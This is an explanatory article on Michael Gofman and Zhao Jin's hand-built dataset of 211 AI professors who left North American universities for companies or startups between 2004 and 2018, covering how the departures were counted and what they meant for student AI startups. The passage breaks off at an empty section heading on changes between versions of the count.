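# Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's data on AI professors leaving universities for industry

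## Who counted the departures, and why

The Gofman–Jin dataset is a list of artificial intelligence (AI) professors at North American universities who took company jobs or founded startups between 2004 and 2018. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, two finance researchers, compiled it by hand from LinkedIn profiles. They counted 211 such professors in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022). They call the movement an "AI brain drain", though economists usually use "brain drain" to describe skilled workers emigrating. They apply the term both to professors who gave up their university posts and to those who kept them while also working for companies.

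Neither author is a computer scientist. Gofman was an assistant professor of finance at the University of Rochester when the project began and is now a senior lecturer at the Hebrew University. His Hebrew University Business School staff page, *Dr. Michael Gofman*, lists AI last of ten research areas, after subjects such as financial networks and systemic risk. Jin was Gofman's PhD student at Rochester and joined the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in China in 2020, according to the school's page *JIN Zhao*.

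The idea came from articles Gofman noticed around 2017 about professors who had left for large technology companies or their own startups, as he recalled in *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021), an essay for the Rochester business school's blog. Similar stories were easy to find that year. Slashdot's *'We Can't Compete'* reposted one from the Guardian about a student at Imperial College London who left with a year of studies remaining, for a salary at Apple five times what the university could pay. Gofman worried that students and colleagues would learn less from these professors once they were gone.

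The project had modest funding. Jin held a $10,500 grant for 2018–2019 from the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship research, as CKGSB's *金钊* records. The Sloan Foundation (2020) gave Rochester $50,000, with Gofman as investigator, to study what happens to students when AI professors leave. The first draft was public by September 2019, so the Sloan grant presumably paid for the revisions rather than the original count. The finished article, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), came out in the Journal of Finance in February 2024. The journal's associate editors picked it for one of that year's corporate finance prizes, worth $10,000, according to The Brattle Group, the consultancy that sponsors them.

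### What the companies had to offer

Gofman and Jin separate tenured from tenure-track professors because those on the tenure track may not have left by choice. A tenure-track professor is on probation for a permanent post and may have to leave if the university denies them tenure. A tenured professor who resigns to join Google already has a permanent post and has chosen to give up a very secure job.

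Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, changed the market for AI professors. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns from examples. In a New York Times article on the first draft of Gofman and Jin's paper, Metz (2019) described one that learns to recognize a dog from thousands of dog photos. Industry had largely ignored the technique until about 2010. In 2012, a neural network running on graphics chips won the ImageNet Challenge, an annual contest in labeling photographs, with a far lower error rate than the runner-up. The following year, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold a startup from his lab to Google and went to work there with two graduate students.

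Few people knew the technique well, and many of them were professors. Universities had little hope of matching the offers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census earnings data for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2001, the top 1% of earners made $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, about half as much. By 2021, they made $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, about a fifth as much (all in 2015 dollars).

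Besides pay, companies offered professors the computing power and data that deep learning needs, which few universities could afford, and the chance to put their work in front of a huge number of users. Professors also had reasons to found companies. Their startups in Gofman and Jin's sample raised $23 million on average in under two years, and other firms bought a fifth of them. Some founders kept their tenured posts. AI labs were still drawing faculty away in September 2026, when Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, blamed the labs' computing power, data and prospective stock-market listings, as The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reported.

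### The question about student startups

Gofman and Jin built the dataset to learn whether students start fewer AI companies after their AI professors leave. The answer was not obvious. The economist Edward Lazear had argued that entrepreneurs do best with a balance of skills rather than mastery of one, and a founder with broad skills can hire people who know AI. Free software and online courses might also make up for a professor's departure. Gofman gave examples on both sides. Sergey Brin and Larry Page studied AI at a university before founding Google, but Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg dropped out.

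To test this, Gofman and Jin took startup records from Crunchbase, a commercial database, and picked out AI companies by keyword. Their sample covers 84 North American universities that had each produced at least one AI founder before 2010. In the sample, 504 graduates of these universities finished their highest degree in 2010–2018 and then founded AI startups, 432 in total. A comparison group of 1,531 graduates founded other information-technology (IT) companies.

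For each university and graduating year, they set the number of founders against the departure rate, the yearly share of the university's AI professors who left, in earlier years:

ln(1 + AI founders) = university effect + graduation-year effect + β × departure rate + γ × department ranking + error

The university effect accounts for permanent advantages, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. The year effect accounts for trends common to all universities, including recent graduates having had less time to start companies. β then measures whether a university produced fewer AI founders after losing professors than its own norm, relative to other universities in the same year.

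Gofman and Jin measured departures over two periods, one to three years and four to six years before students graduated. Students would often have overlapped with a professor who left in the more recent period, but most would have arrived too late to meet one who left in the earlier period.

The table gives Gofman and Jin's estimates of β, with standard errors in parentheses. The funding columns come from a similar regression on the money each startup raised in its early rounds.

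| Departures | AI founders | Other IT founders | AI startup funding | Other IT startup funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured, 4–6 years before graduation | −3.9 (1.1) | −3.0 (2.4) | −18.9 (5.8) | 0.2 (4.8) |
| Tenured, 1–3 years before | −0.8 (0.6) | −0.1 (1.3) | −7.9 (3.6) | 5.0 (3.4) |
| Untenured, 4–6 years before | 0.2 (1.8) | 1.2 (1.6) | 13.8 (20.7) | −9.9 (6.5) |
| Untenured, 1–3 years before | −2.8 (2.2) | −4.2 (2.8) | 24.5 (20.4) | 1.7 (13.9) |

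A one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders. The startups that graduates founded also raised about 20% less early funding, which is $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million. Untenured departures had no significant effect on either outcome, and no kind of departure had a significant effect on non-AI startups.

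An average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop is less than a tenth of a founder a year. But that drop is for a one-standard-deviation rise in brain drain, which is only 1.2 percentage points. At a university with seven AI professors, about the average, a single tenured departure in three years raises the rate by nearly five points, four times as much. When Gofman and Jin instead measured only whether any tenured professor had left in those three years, the estimated drop was about 20% (strictly, in one plus the number of founders). The 2019 draft had a larger headline figure than 5%, 13% fewer founders after what Metz called a significant increase in departures, though the two may not be on the same scale.

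Among AI professors, only the departures of deep learning professors had a clear negative effect. When tenured professors left, the damage was almost entirely at universities with a top-10 computer science department. Founders with a master's degree or a PhD accounted for most of the effect, which was not significant for founders with only a bachelor's degree.

The funding results are shakier than the founder results because they rest on only 238 founder–startup pairs. Tenured departures one to three years before graduation were also associated with about 17% less funding, which fits poorly with the idea that only students who missed the professor suffer. Gofman and Jin reply that this effect loses significance when they drop founders with master's degrees, whose short programs leave little time to overlap with any professor. It does, but that looks more like lost precision than a vanished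 effect, since the estimate grew from −7.9 to −11.1 while its standard error more than doubled on a sample of 138.

The non-AI comparison needs similar caution. The funding estimate after early tenured departures is close to zero, but the estimate for the number of founders is −3.0, not far from the −3.9 for AI. The margin of error on the −3.0 includes both zero and an effect as large as the one for AI.

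### Did the departures cause the drop?

Gofman and Jin think the departures led students to found fewer AI startups. They argue that if professors leave because companies offer more money, data and computing power, the cause lies mostly outside the university and is unlikely to be a local problem that also discourages students. They add that non-AI startups from the same universities showed no significant decline. A slump in the local economy doesn't explain much either, since 87% of the AI founders set up in a different city from their university.

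They also checked other explanations. If professors had hired away the best students, the most recent departures should have mattered most, and more money raised by professors' own startups should have predicted fewer student founders. Neither was true. To test whether strong applicants had started avoiding the depleted departments, Gofman and Jin traced 424 AI PhD students who had won prestigious fellowships, and found no sign that these students enrolled less often where professors had left. They settle on the explanation that students who never had the chance to learn advanced AI from these professors were less able to build companies on it.

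This evidence makes a causal reading plausible but does not prove it. Professors did not leave at random, and Gofman and Jin concede that they could not randomly assign departures to industry. A decline specific to AI seems the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If a university had neglected its AI group for years, professors might leave and later students might learn less as a result, while the university's other startups would carry on as before. Controlling for the department's ranking would account for some of this, but not necessarily all.

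Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, had a different objection. Students who don't start companies may still work in AI, he pointed out in Metz's article: "They just may be doing this in other ways." Gofman and Jin counted founders and did not follow the graduates who took jobs, so a student who went to work on AI at Google looks the same in their data as one who left the field. This doesn't contradict their finding that student startups fell, but it makes the fall weak evidence of a decline in AI talent.

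### Gofman's wider argument

Gofman went further in the 2021 essay than in the published study, granting that departing professors will innovate in their new jobs but arguing that they give up the chance to train the next generation, which hurts innovation across the economy. A Google spokesman was less concerned, telling Metz that the company had given over $250 million to academic research since 2005 and that many professors who came to Google later returned to their universities.

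Facebook promoted "dual affiliation", in which a professor splits the week between company and campus, as a way to share talent without emptying departments. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80% of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University, as Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two co-authors attacked the arrangement as bad for students and for research. Gofman's follow-up work supported this criticism, finding that partial departures did more harm to student startups than full ones. Gofman argued that a professor with two jobs has less attention for students and still occupies the post, so the university cannot hire a full-time replacement. But he also noted that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep an affiliation. If so, some of the extra harm may be due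 to their prominence, and would have occurred even if they had left completely.

Gofman found that the effect of a full departure on startups depended heavily on the replacement. The harm grew when the university filled the post with someone untenured or from a lower-ranked institution. Hiring someone with similar credentials left no measurable effect. That would make the problem fixable in principle, although a university that has lost a professor to a salary it could not match may struggle to hire another of the same standing.

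He also suggested that society may be trading long-term growth for quicker innovation inside companies, without trying to put a number on it.

The 2022 manuscript does not report the results on partial departures or replacements, though the replacement finding dates from the 2019 draft. The essay gives no estimates or sample sizes for either result, so both are best treated as leads that need checking. Gofman and Jin are more careful about growth than Gofman was when writing alone. They write that they did not study the brain drain's short-term economic benefits or its long-term effects on welfare, and they leave both to future research.

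## How the departures were identified and turned into rates

The results on student startups all depend on knowing which AI professors left which universities, and when. Universities list their current professors but rarely say what became of those who left. Even listing a field's current professors takes a research project, and *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (2018) used software to do it. Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn, where people post their own job histories with dates, so a single page can show both a professorship and the company job that followed it.

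### Finding the professors

Gofman and Jin used Google to look for LinkedIn profiles that contained the word "professor" and at least one of six terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, natural language processing, computer vision and autonomous driving. Because this search only finds people who describe themselves in those words, they also looked up 7,650 reviewers and program committee members, who judge submitted papers, on LinkedIn. These names came from three large AI conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) between 2008 and 2018. The two searches together produced 14,532 profiles.

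Gofman and Jin did not restrict either search to computer science departments, because mathematicians, roboticists and others also do AI research. The two searches could still have missed some specialists, such as a robotics professor who reviewed only for robotics conferences and whose profile used none of the six terms. The study used "robotics" as a keyword to identify AI startups, but not to search for professors.

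Gofman and Jin narrowed the 14,532 people to tenured and tenure-track professors, which left 4,086 profiles (28%). Conference reviewers include doctoral students and company researchers, and many people with "professor" in their title are outside the tenure system. Gofman and Jin dropped people who had only ever held titles such as adjunct, clinical or research professor. They checked past as well as current titles because a tenured professor who resigns to join a company may keep teaching part-time as an adjunct.

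### Dating and classifying a move

They then went through these profiles for professors who had moved from a university to a company or added a company post to a university one. They dated each departure from the first day of the company affiliation, and classified it in four ways:

| Classification | Rule |
|---|---|
| Full or partial | Full if the professor left the academic post completely, partial if they kept a university affiliation |
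| Company job or startup | Whether the professor went to work for a company or founded one |
| Tenured or untenured | Associate and full professors count as tenured, assistant professors as untenured |
| Deep learning or other AI | Deep learning if the professor had published papers that used deep neural networks or developed new deep learning techniques |

LinkedIn was not enough for the deep learning label, so they read each professor's website and Google Scholar page, which lists a researcher's publications.

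Elena Park, an invented professor, has a profile that lists an assistant professorship from 2007, an associate professorship at the same university from 2013 to June 2017, and a job as a research scientist at Google from September 2016. The keyword search finds her profile because it mentions computer vision, and the name search also finds it because she reviewed for NeurIPS in 2014. She stays in the sample after filtering because she has held tenure-track posts.

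Her departure counts from September 2016, when she started at Google, although she kept her university post for another nine months, perhaps on leave. She then gave up the post, so her move counts as a full departure to a company job. She counts as tenured because she was an associate professor, and as a deep learning professor because she had published papers on convolutional networks, a type of neural network often used on images.

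If Park had kept her professorship, she would count as a partial departure, even if she worked for Google only one day a week. Gofman and Jin include part-time jobs and give no minimum number of hours, so she would count as much as someone like Yann LeCun, who worked mostly for Facebook. The published rules don't make clear how they would classify her if she had resigned and then taught a course as an adjunct, since she would have left her academic post but kept a university affiliation.

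The deep learning rule has a gap too, because it doesn't specify when the papers had to appear. A professor who left in 2008 and took up neural networks at a company several years later could count as a deep learning professor, even though their university students never had the chance to learn the technique from them. I expect few such cases among the later departures, because deep learning was already popular by then.

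### From departures to rates

Losing one professor matters more to a group of five than to a group of 45, the largest in the sample. Gofman and Jin therefore divide the number of departures by the size of the group:

departure rate = AI professors who left the university in a year ÷ AI professors at the university in the same year

Gofman and Jin took the number of AI professors from CSRankings, a public ranking of computer science departments based on publications at selective conferences. Universities had an average of 7 AI professors in a given year, with a median of 6. According to its FAQ, CSRankings lists only full-time, tenure-track faculty who can supervise computer science PhD students on their own, including those in other departments. This suits the study, which also looked for AI professors outside computer science.

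Suppose Park's university had 20 AI professors in 2016 and she was the only one to leave. The departure rate that year is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If nobody left in 2015 or 2017, the average over the three years is (0 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 1.7%. The study would assign this rate to students graduating in 2018 for departures one to three years earlier.

Gofman and Jin average over several years because they can't date departures precisely. Some professors take a leave of absence before they resign, and others build a startup while the university still employs them. Averaging reduces this problem, but an error at the edge of a window can still move a departure into or out of it. Whether Park left in 2016 or 2017 makes no difference for the class of 2018, whose window includes both years, as long as the group stayed the same size. But the window for the class of 2017 ends in 2016, so a departure dated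 2017 would not count for that class.

The tenured rate divides tenured departures by all AI professors, not just tenured ones, and the untenured and deep learning rates work the same way. These rates therefore don't give the chance that a professor of a given kind will leave. If 5 of the 20 AI professors at Park's university were untenured and one of those five left, the untenured rate would be 5%, though the university would have lost 20% of its untenured AI professors.

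The rates swing widely when a university has few AI professors. The sample has 756 combinations of university and year (84 universities over nine years), and in 334 of them the university had fewer than five AI professors. One departure from a group of four is a rate of 25% in a single year and more than 8% averaged over three. To limit the influence of extreme values, Gofman and Jin replaced those above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. For departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation, this cap is 6.7%, the rate for one departure from a group of five. A university that lost one of its two AI professors would also be assigned 6.7%, instead of 16.7%.

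In 45 of those 334 combinations, the university had no AI professors, so the departure rate is undefined. The main regressions include these combinations, presumably with a rate of zero. Including them seems harmless, since the estimates barely change when Gofman and Jin leave them out.

The windows also keep some of the later departures in the dataset from affecting the startup results. The last class in the study graduated in 2018, so the four-to-six-year window covers only departures from 2004 to 2014. Park's 2016 departure would first enter that window for the class of 2020, which is outside the sample. The 40 departures in 2018 enter none of the rates in the startup regressions, because even the most recent window for the class of 2018 ends in 2017.

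### How many professors the searches missed

Gofman and Jin checked their LinkedIn sample against the AI faculty lists of Stanford and MIT, which have top-10 computer science departments, and of the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, San Diego, which rank in the middle. They chose these four mainly because the universities' websites also list AI professors from other departments. They removed from the lists people who had arrived after 2018, visitors, and a few professors from fields such as philosophy and linguistics, then looked for everyone else among the 4,086 profiles.

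| University | AI professors checked | Found in the sample | Missed | Missed and without a LinkedIn profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 37 | 29 (78%) | 8 | 3 |
| MIT | 43 | 30 (70%) | 13 | 10 |
| UT Austin | 31 | 20 (65%) | 11 | 11 |
| UC San Diego | 22 | 16 (73%) | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 133 | 95 (71%) | 38 | 29 |

Most of the professors the searches missed were not on LinkedIn. The searches found 95 of the 104 professors who were on LinkedIn (91%), so better keywords would not have helped much at these universities.

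The test is less informative about professors outside computer science, although including them was one of its purposes. Gofman and Jin report a single coverage rate for each university, without breaking it down by department. They put the computer science share at UC San Diego at 62%, but their counts, 13 of 35, make it 37%. This error doesn't affect the coverage rates.

Gofman and Jin conclude that coverage of roughly 70% is unlikely to bias the sample in a particular direction. That doesn't follow from the percentage alone, because the direction of any bias depends on whether the people the sample missed were more or less likely to leave for industry than those it found.

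A bigger problem with applying the result to departures is that everyone in the test was still on a university's website. Professors who had left completely, who make up two-thirds of the 211 departures, would normally have disappeared from these lists. So the test measures how well the sample covers professors who stayed and some who left partially, but not how well it covers leavers as a whole.

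Coverage of leavers could be higher or lower than 71%. People who work at companies probably have more use for a LinkedIn profile than professors who plan to stay in academia. But someone who left in 2005 may no longer mention the professorship, and the conference name lists only begin in 2008.

Dividing 211 by 0.71 gives about 297 departures, which illustrates how large the undercount could be. This figure is an estimate of the total only if the searches found leavers at the same rate as they found the professors in the test. If every leaver had a LinkedIn profile and the searches found 91% of them, the total would be about 231. If the searches found 50% of leavers, it would be 422. The test results can't be used to choose between these totals.

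A better test would start with professors known to have left, and CSRankings' records could help. According to the project's guide for contributors, *Computer Science Rankings*, volunteers can report a professor's move to industry and name the company, and the project archives the old entry instead of deleting it. Someone could check how many of the archived professors who left before 2019 appear among the 211. The archive will also have gaps, but they are unlikely to be exactly the same as those in Gofman and Jin's data.

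### Other sources of error

The count relied on what professors chose to put on their LinkedIn profiles. A professor who never added a part-time company job is counted as having stayed. One who resigned but never put an end date on the university post is counted as a partial departure, so the split between full and partial departures is probably less reliable than the total. Akcigit and colleagues used Census employment records instead of LinkedIn, and CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* used computing departments' reports of where departing faculty went.

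Another problem with the rate is that its departures come from LinkedIn, while its count of AI professors comes from CSRankings. The 84 universities had about 600 AI professors in an average year, or 7 each, far fewer than the 4,086 people in the LinkedIn sample. Much of the gap is probably not an error, since the LinkedIn sample covers many years and was not limited to those 84 universities when the search began. But the definitions of an AI professor also differ. A statistics professor who mentions machine learning on LinkedIn and then joins Amazon can count as a departure without ever having counted as an AI professor in CSRankings. Such cases make the rate too high, although missed departures have the opposite effect.

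A departure can also lower the CSRankings count. The project currently removes professors from its list when they move to industry. Its contribution rules also require at least a 75% university appointment, and faculty who are more than 25% in industry go in a separate file. Gofman and Jin don't specify which version of the list they used. If they calculated past group sizes from a list that no longer included the professors who had left, those groups would look too small. Park's university would have 19 AI professors in 2016 instead of 20, and a departure rate of 5.3% instead of 5%. For one departure from a group of five, the rate would rise from 20% to 25%.

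The tenure labels have a more predictable error. Treating every associate professor as tenured is a reasonable shortcut, but some universities promote people to that rank before deciding on tenure. Associate professor without tenure is a normal step at MIT, according to its *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty*. Professors there get the promotion for satisfactory progress, within a pre-tenure period that normally lasts eight years.

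Carnegie Mellon University's *Appointment and Tenure Policy* (1990) similarly allows an assistant professor to serve two three-year terms and then become an associate professor without tenure, with the tenure decision coming as late as the ninth year. The dataset counts all 16 professors who left Carnegie Mellon as tenured, but under these rules some could have been associate professors still waiting for a decision.

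This matters because Gofman and Jin separated the two groups to set aside people who might have left involuntarily, and an associate professor without tenure can still be denied it. The shortcut mostly errs by counting untenured professors as tenured. Carnegie Mellon, for instance, must promote an assistant professor when it grants tenure, so the shortcut can mislabel only untenured professors there. LinkedIn titles rarely show whether an associate professor has tenure, so correcting the labels would mean finding out when each one received it.

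## What the data show about timing, tenure, universities and employers

Gofman and Jin found one AI professor who moved to industry in 2004, and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. The other 130 moved between 2005 and 2016, an average of about 11 a year. The last two years of the fifteen-year period account for 38% of the departures.

In 2017 and 2018, professors left at nearly four times the average pace of 2005–2016. That average is a more reliable baseline than 2004, when the searches found only one departure. The 40-fold rise from 2004 is almost meaningless because it depends so heavily on that count. If the searches missed a single leaver that year, the true increase would be 20-fold.

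### Did deep learning cause the rise?

Akcigit and colleagues found that pay for the top earners in industry began to rise sharply around the time of the 2012 ImageNet result, and that moves out of academia sped up around 2017. The rise in pay could plausibly have led to the departures a few years later, since professors have students and grants to consider before they leave.

But yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish the effect of deep learning from that of other changes in those years. Technology and car companies were also racing to build driverless cars, and Metz writes that this drew another wave of academics out of universities. Recent leavers may also have been easier to find on LinkedIn than those who left in 2005. Of the 211 leavers, 120 (57%) were not deep learning professors. The deep learning boom may have raised demand for them too, as companies built whole AI teams, but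 the count alone is not enough to confirm that.

Akcigit and colleagues point out that the later acceleration coincided with the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. That paper can't explain moves in the first half of 2017 and probably explains few in the second. Gofman and Jin's data end in 2018, so they cover almost none of the period in which transformers changed the industry.

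### Growth in the rate

AI faculties were growing as well, so departures would have risen somewhat even if each professor had remained equally likely to leave. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) used CSRankings data and found that the number of AI faculty had nearly doubled over the past decade. Computer science as a whole grew more slowly. Tenure-track faculty in the departments that answered an annual survey increased by 27% between 2011 and 2020, according to *AI Faculty Shortages*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Neither period matches 2004–2018, but growth on this scale is far too small to explain a fourfold rise in departures.

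The departure rate, which takes faculty size into account, averaged 0.6% a year for the windows four to six years before students graduated and 1.2% for the windows one to three years before. The first figure draws on departures from 2004 to 2014 and the second on departures from 2007 to 2017, so the average doubled when the windows moved forward by three years.

These averages probably understate how steep the rise was at the end, because the two periods share eight years and the middle years carry the most weight. A departure in 2012 counts in the later windows for three graduating classes (2013, 2014 and 2015), while one in 2017 counts only in the window for the class of 2018, and one in 2018 counts in none.

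The 1.2% figure is Gofman and Jin's average across universities, not the chance that a given AI professor left in a given year. A university with four AI professors counts as much as one with 40. Suppose the larger one loses two professors in a year and the smaller one loses none. Their rates are 5% and 0%, which average 2.5%, but together they lost two of 44 professors, or 4.5%. Most universities in the sample had no departures in a typical window, which keeps the average low even when a few departments are losing people quickly.

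Calculating the share of all AI professors who left in 2018 would require the total number that year. CSET estimated from CSRankings data collected in November 2021 that at least 900 tenure-track professors at US universities could supervise PhD-level AI research. Forty departures would be 4.4% of 900. The comparison is loose, because 900 is a lower bound from three years later and the 40 may include people from Canadian universities, but it suggests that a few percent of the field left that year.

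CSET doubted that losses to industry were the main reason universities struggled to teach enough AI. The number of computer science students in the surveyed departments roughly tripled between 2011 and 2020, and CSET concluded that universities had not created enough new posts to keep up. This is consistent with a rising departure rate, since a department can lose more professors than before and still be short of teachers mainly because it has three times as many students.

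### Tenure and field

Of the 211 leavers, 143 (68%) were tenured and 68 were not. Some of the 68 may have left because their universities denied them tenure. LinkedIn profiles give the dates of a move but not the reason, so Gofman and Jin can't remove these cases individually and instead rely on the split between tenured and untenured leavers.

The rise in the departure rate came from tenured professors. Their rate rose from 0.3% in the earlier window to 0.9% in the later one, while the untenured rate stayed at 0.3%. These are small, rounded averages, so the tripling is only approximate, but they make it unlikely that failed tenure cases drove the increase.

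Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers drove the rise in moves to industry. This looks like the opposite result, but the two studies count different people. Akcigit and colleagues include anyone who has published a paper, works mainly in AI and is employed mainly by a university, so postdoctoral researchers can count. If many postdocs left for Google, their figures would rise but Gofman and Jin's would not change.

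Deep learning professors made up 91 of the leavers (43%), and about 70 of them (77%) had tenure. That leaves 73 tenured professors among the other 120 leavers (61%). The deep learning group's greater seniority fits Gofman and Jin's suggestion that companies wanted established researchers to lead their labs.

Gofman and Jin don't report the corresponding shares among professors who stayed, so neither the 43% nor the 68% shows who was more likely to leave. If 70% of all AI professors had tenure, for example, it would be unremarkable that 68% of those who left had it. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) addresses this question for deep learning with a survival analysis, which compares how soon members of different groups experience an event. It found that researchers who used deep learning were much more likely to move to industry than other AI researchers.

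The departure rate for deep learning professors rose from 0.1% to 0.3% between the earlier and later windows, while the rate for other AI professors rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Deep learning departures grew faster in proportion, but professors in other areas of AI accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase and for most departures in both windows.

### How influential were the leavers?

Gofman and Jin estimated the departing professors' influence from citations, the number of times other publications refer to a researcher's work. For each university that lost someone in a given year, they divided the leavers' citations by those of all its professors in the LinkedIn sample. The average share was around 5% between 2005 and 2011, and reached almost 19% in 2018.

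The 19% figure for 2018 is the average share of AI citations lost by the 21 North American universities that lost someone that year, not the share lost by all North American universities combined. It leaves out universities that lost nobody, where the share would have been zero. It also gives each of the 21 equal weight. If one university loses 30% of its 100,000 citations and another loses 5% of its 400,000, the average is 17.5%, but the two together have lost only 10% of their citations.

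Part of the increase may come from universities losing several people at once. The 21 universities lost 40 professors in 2018, or about two each. If the typical affected university lost only one in the earlier years, the share per leaver rose from about 5% to about 10%, a much smaller change than in the headline figures. This rough calculation still suggests that the leavers became more prominent. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* also found that industry tends to recruit influential researchers.

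In the 2021 essay, Gofman treated citations as a measure of quality and called the loss in 2018 unprecedented. But citations also depend on a field's popularity. As deep learning spread, more people cited existing papers on it, so a professor's share of citations could grow without any new work. The calculation also counts a partial leaver's citations in full, even if that professor still teaches and publishes at the university.

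Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average afterwards, while their patents increased by 530%.

### Which universities lost the most

Carnegie Mellon lost 16 professors, all counted as tenured, followed by the University of Washington with 12 and Berkeley with 11. Georgia Tech lost nine, Stanford eight and Toronto seven. Gofman and Jin write that eight of the Washington professors were tenured and four were untenured, but the label on their chart appears to show nine tenured.

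Well-known departments lost the most professors, but other departments lost some too. The top three universities account for 39 departures, or 18% of the total. The 15 universities named in the chart lost 104 professors, just under half. No other university can have lost more than four, so the remaining 107 departures must have come from at least 27 more universities.

These counts are a poor guide to which departments had the highest departure rates, because a large department can lose many people at a modest rate. Sixteen departures over fifteen years from a group of 45 would be 2.4% a year, while four from a group of seven over the same period would be 3.8%.

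Carnegie Mellon also shows how much expertise can leave a university without appearing in the dataset. In February 2015, the university announced a partnership with Uber on driverless-car research, involving its National Robotics Engineering Center (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). Uber then hired 40 people from the center, including four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber’s most controversial move yet*, gave the split as six principal investigators, who lead research projects, and 34 engineers, from a staff of more than 100.

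Metz reported that the 40 people who left Carnegie Mellon for Uber included research professors, whom Gofman and Jin exclude because they are not on the tenure track. The engineers and technicians in the group don't qualify either. The dataset has only six professors who went to Uber, from all universities and in all years, so at least 34 of the 40 are not in it. Some of the 40 are in it, since Metz also reported that the study's first draft included people from this group among those who left Carnegie Mellon.

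The hiring damaged the center. Its projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011–2015, but Fortune reported that they were projected to bring in $14 million the following year. Uber later gave the university $5.5 million for robotics faculty and graduate research, and the dean of computer science said he was happy with how things had turned out.

Gofman and Jin's exclusion of research staff makes sense for a study of the professors who teach and supervise future founders. But a measure of how much AI expertise a university has lost would need to include those staff.

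### Where they went

Of the 211 professors, 149 took full-time or part-time jobs at companies and 62 founded startups. Gofman and Jin's chart of employers names only publicly traded companies, which hired 94 of the 149:

| Employer | AI professors hired, 2004–2018 |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 22 |
| Amazon | 16 |
| Microsoft | 12 |
| Facebook | 8 |
| Nvidia | 7 |
| Uber | 6 |
| Apple | 4 |
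| IBM | 3 |
| Alibaba, Intel, Netflix, Samsung | 2 each |
| American Express, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley | 1 each |
| Adobe, Illumina, Lockheed Martin, Toyota | 1 each |
| Companies not named in the chart | 55 |
| Total | 149 |

The 55 hires in the second-to-last row are the total minus the named hires, and presumably went to privately held companies. Gofman and Jin write that publicly traded firms made up 64% of the firms that hired AI professors. That figure is probably a share of the hires rather than of the firms, since 94 is 63% of 149.

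The first four employers in the table hired 58 professors, which is 39% of those who joined companies and 27% of all 211 who left. Either percentage could be quoted as "big tech's share". Slightly more professors founded startups than joined these four companies combined. Gofman and Jin mention finance firms as recruiters of AI professors, but the four in the chart hired one each.

Akcigit and colleagues found that the growth in moves out of academia was mainly in moves to large, established firms rather than startups. They count a firm as established if it has at least 1,000 employees and is at least 20 years old. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to qualify at any point in Gofman and Jin's period, so the two studies' findings on big companies are not fully comparable.

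Professors who founded startups raised more money than student founders did, at least in the later of the two rounds that Gofman and Jin compare. In that round, Series A, which is usually the first large investment after "seed" funding, professors' startups raised an average of $19.8 million. This compared with $16.1 million for founders with PhDs, $12.4 million for those with master's degrees and $9.3 million for those with only bachelor's degrees. The professors' companies were also about a year younger at Series A than those of the bachelor's founders.

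The differences in the seed round were smaller. Professors raised $2.91 million, well above the $1.77 million for founders with bachelor's degrees but almost the same as the $2.85 million for those with master's degrees. Gofman and Jin write that the gap between professors and master's founders is larger than the gap between professors and PhD founders, but their table shows the reverse for seed funding, with PhD founders at $2.56 million. The comparison leaves out 15 of the 62 professor-founders because they started companies with students, so it covers only teams made up entirely of professors.

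## How the count changed and how it compares with later data

Gofman and Jin revised their count after first releasing it, and many articles and reports still quote the older figures. The 2019 draft had 221 departures, ten more than the 2022 manuscript. It can look like a separate study because it had a different title, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital, and Innovation*. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), part of Stanford's yearly series of AI statistics, cited it under that title. A later edition, the AI Index (2021), included an update from Gofman and Jin.

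The table compares the draft, as Metz reported it, with the 2021 update and the 2022 manuscript. A dash means the source's text gives no number.

| Departures | 2019 draft | 2021 update | 2022 manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2004–2018 | 221 | – | 211 |
| Full | 153 | – | 141 |
| Partial | 68 | – | 70 |
| In 2004–2009 | 26 | – | – |
| In 2018 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| In 2019 | – | 33 | – |
| To Google and DeepMind | 23 | – | 22 |
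| To Amazon | 17 | – | 16 |
| To Microsoft | 13 | – | 12 |
| To Facebook | 7 | – | 8 |
| To Uber | 7 | – | 6 |
| From Carnegie Mellon | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| From the University of Washington | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| From Georgia Tech | – | 14 | 9 |

The 2018 figure differs in all three versions, so it is the quickest way to tell them apart. The published article seems to have kept the manuscript's main totals. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites the Journal of Finance study for 211 departures, 149 to company jobs and 62 to startups.

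### What changed between versions

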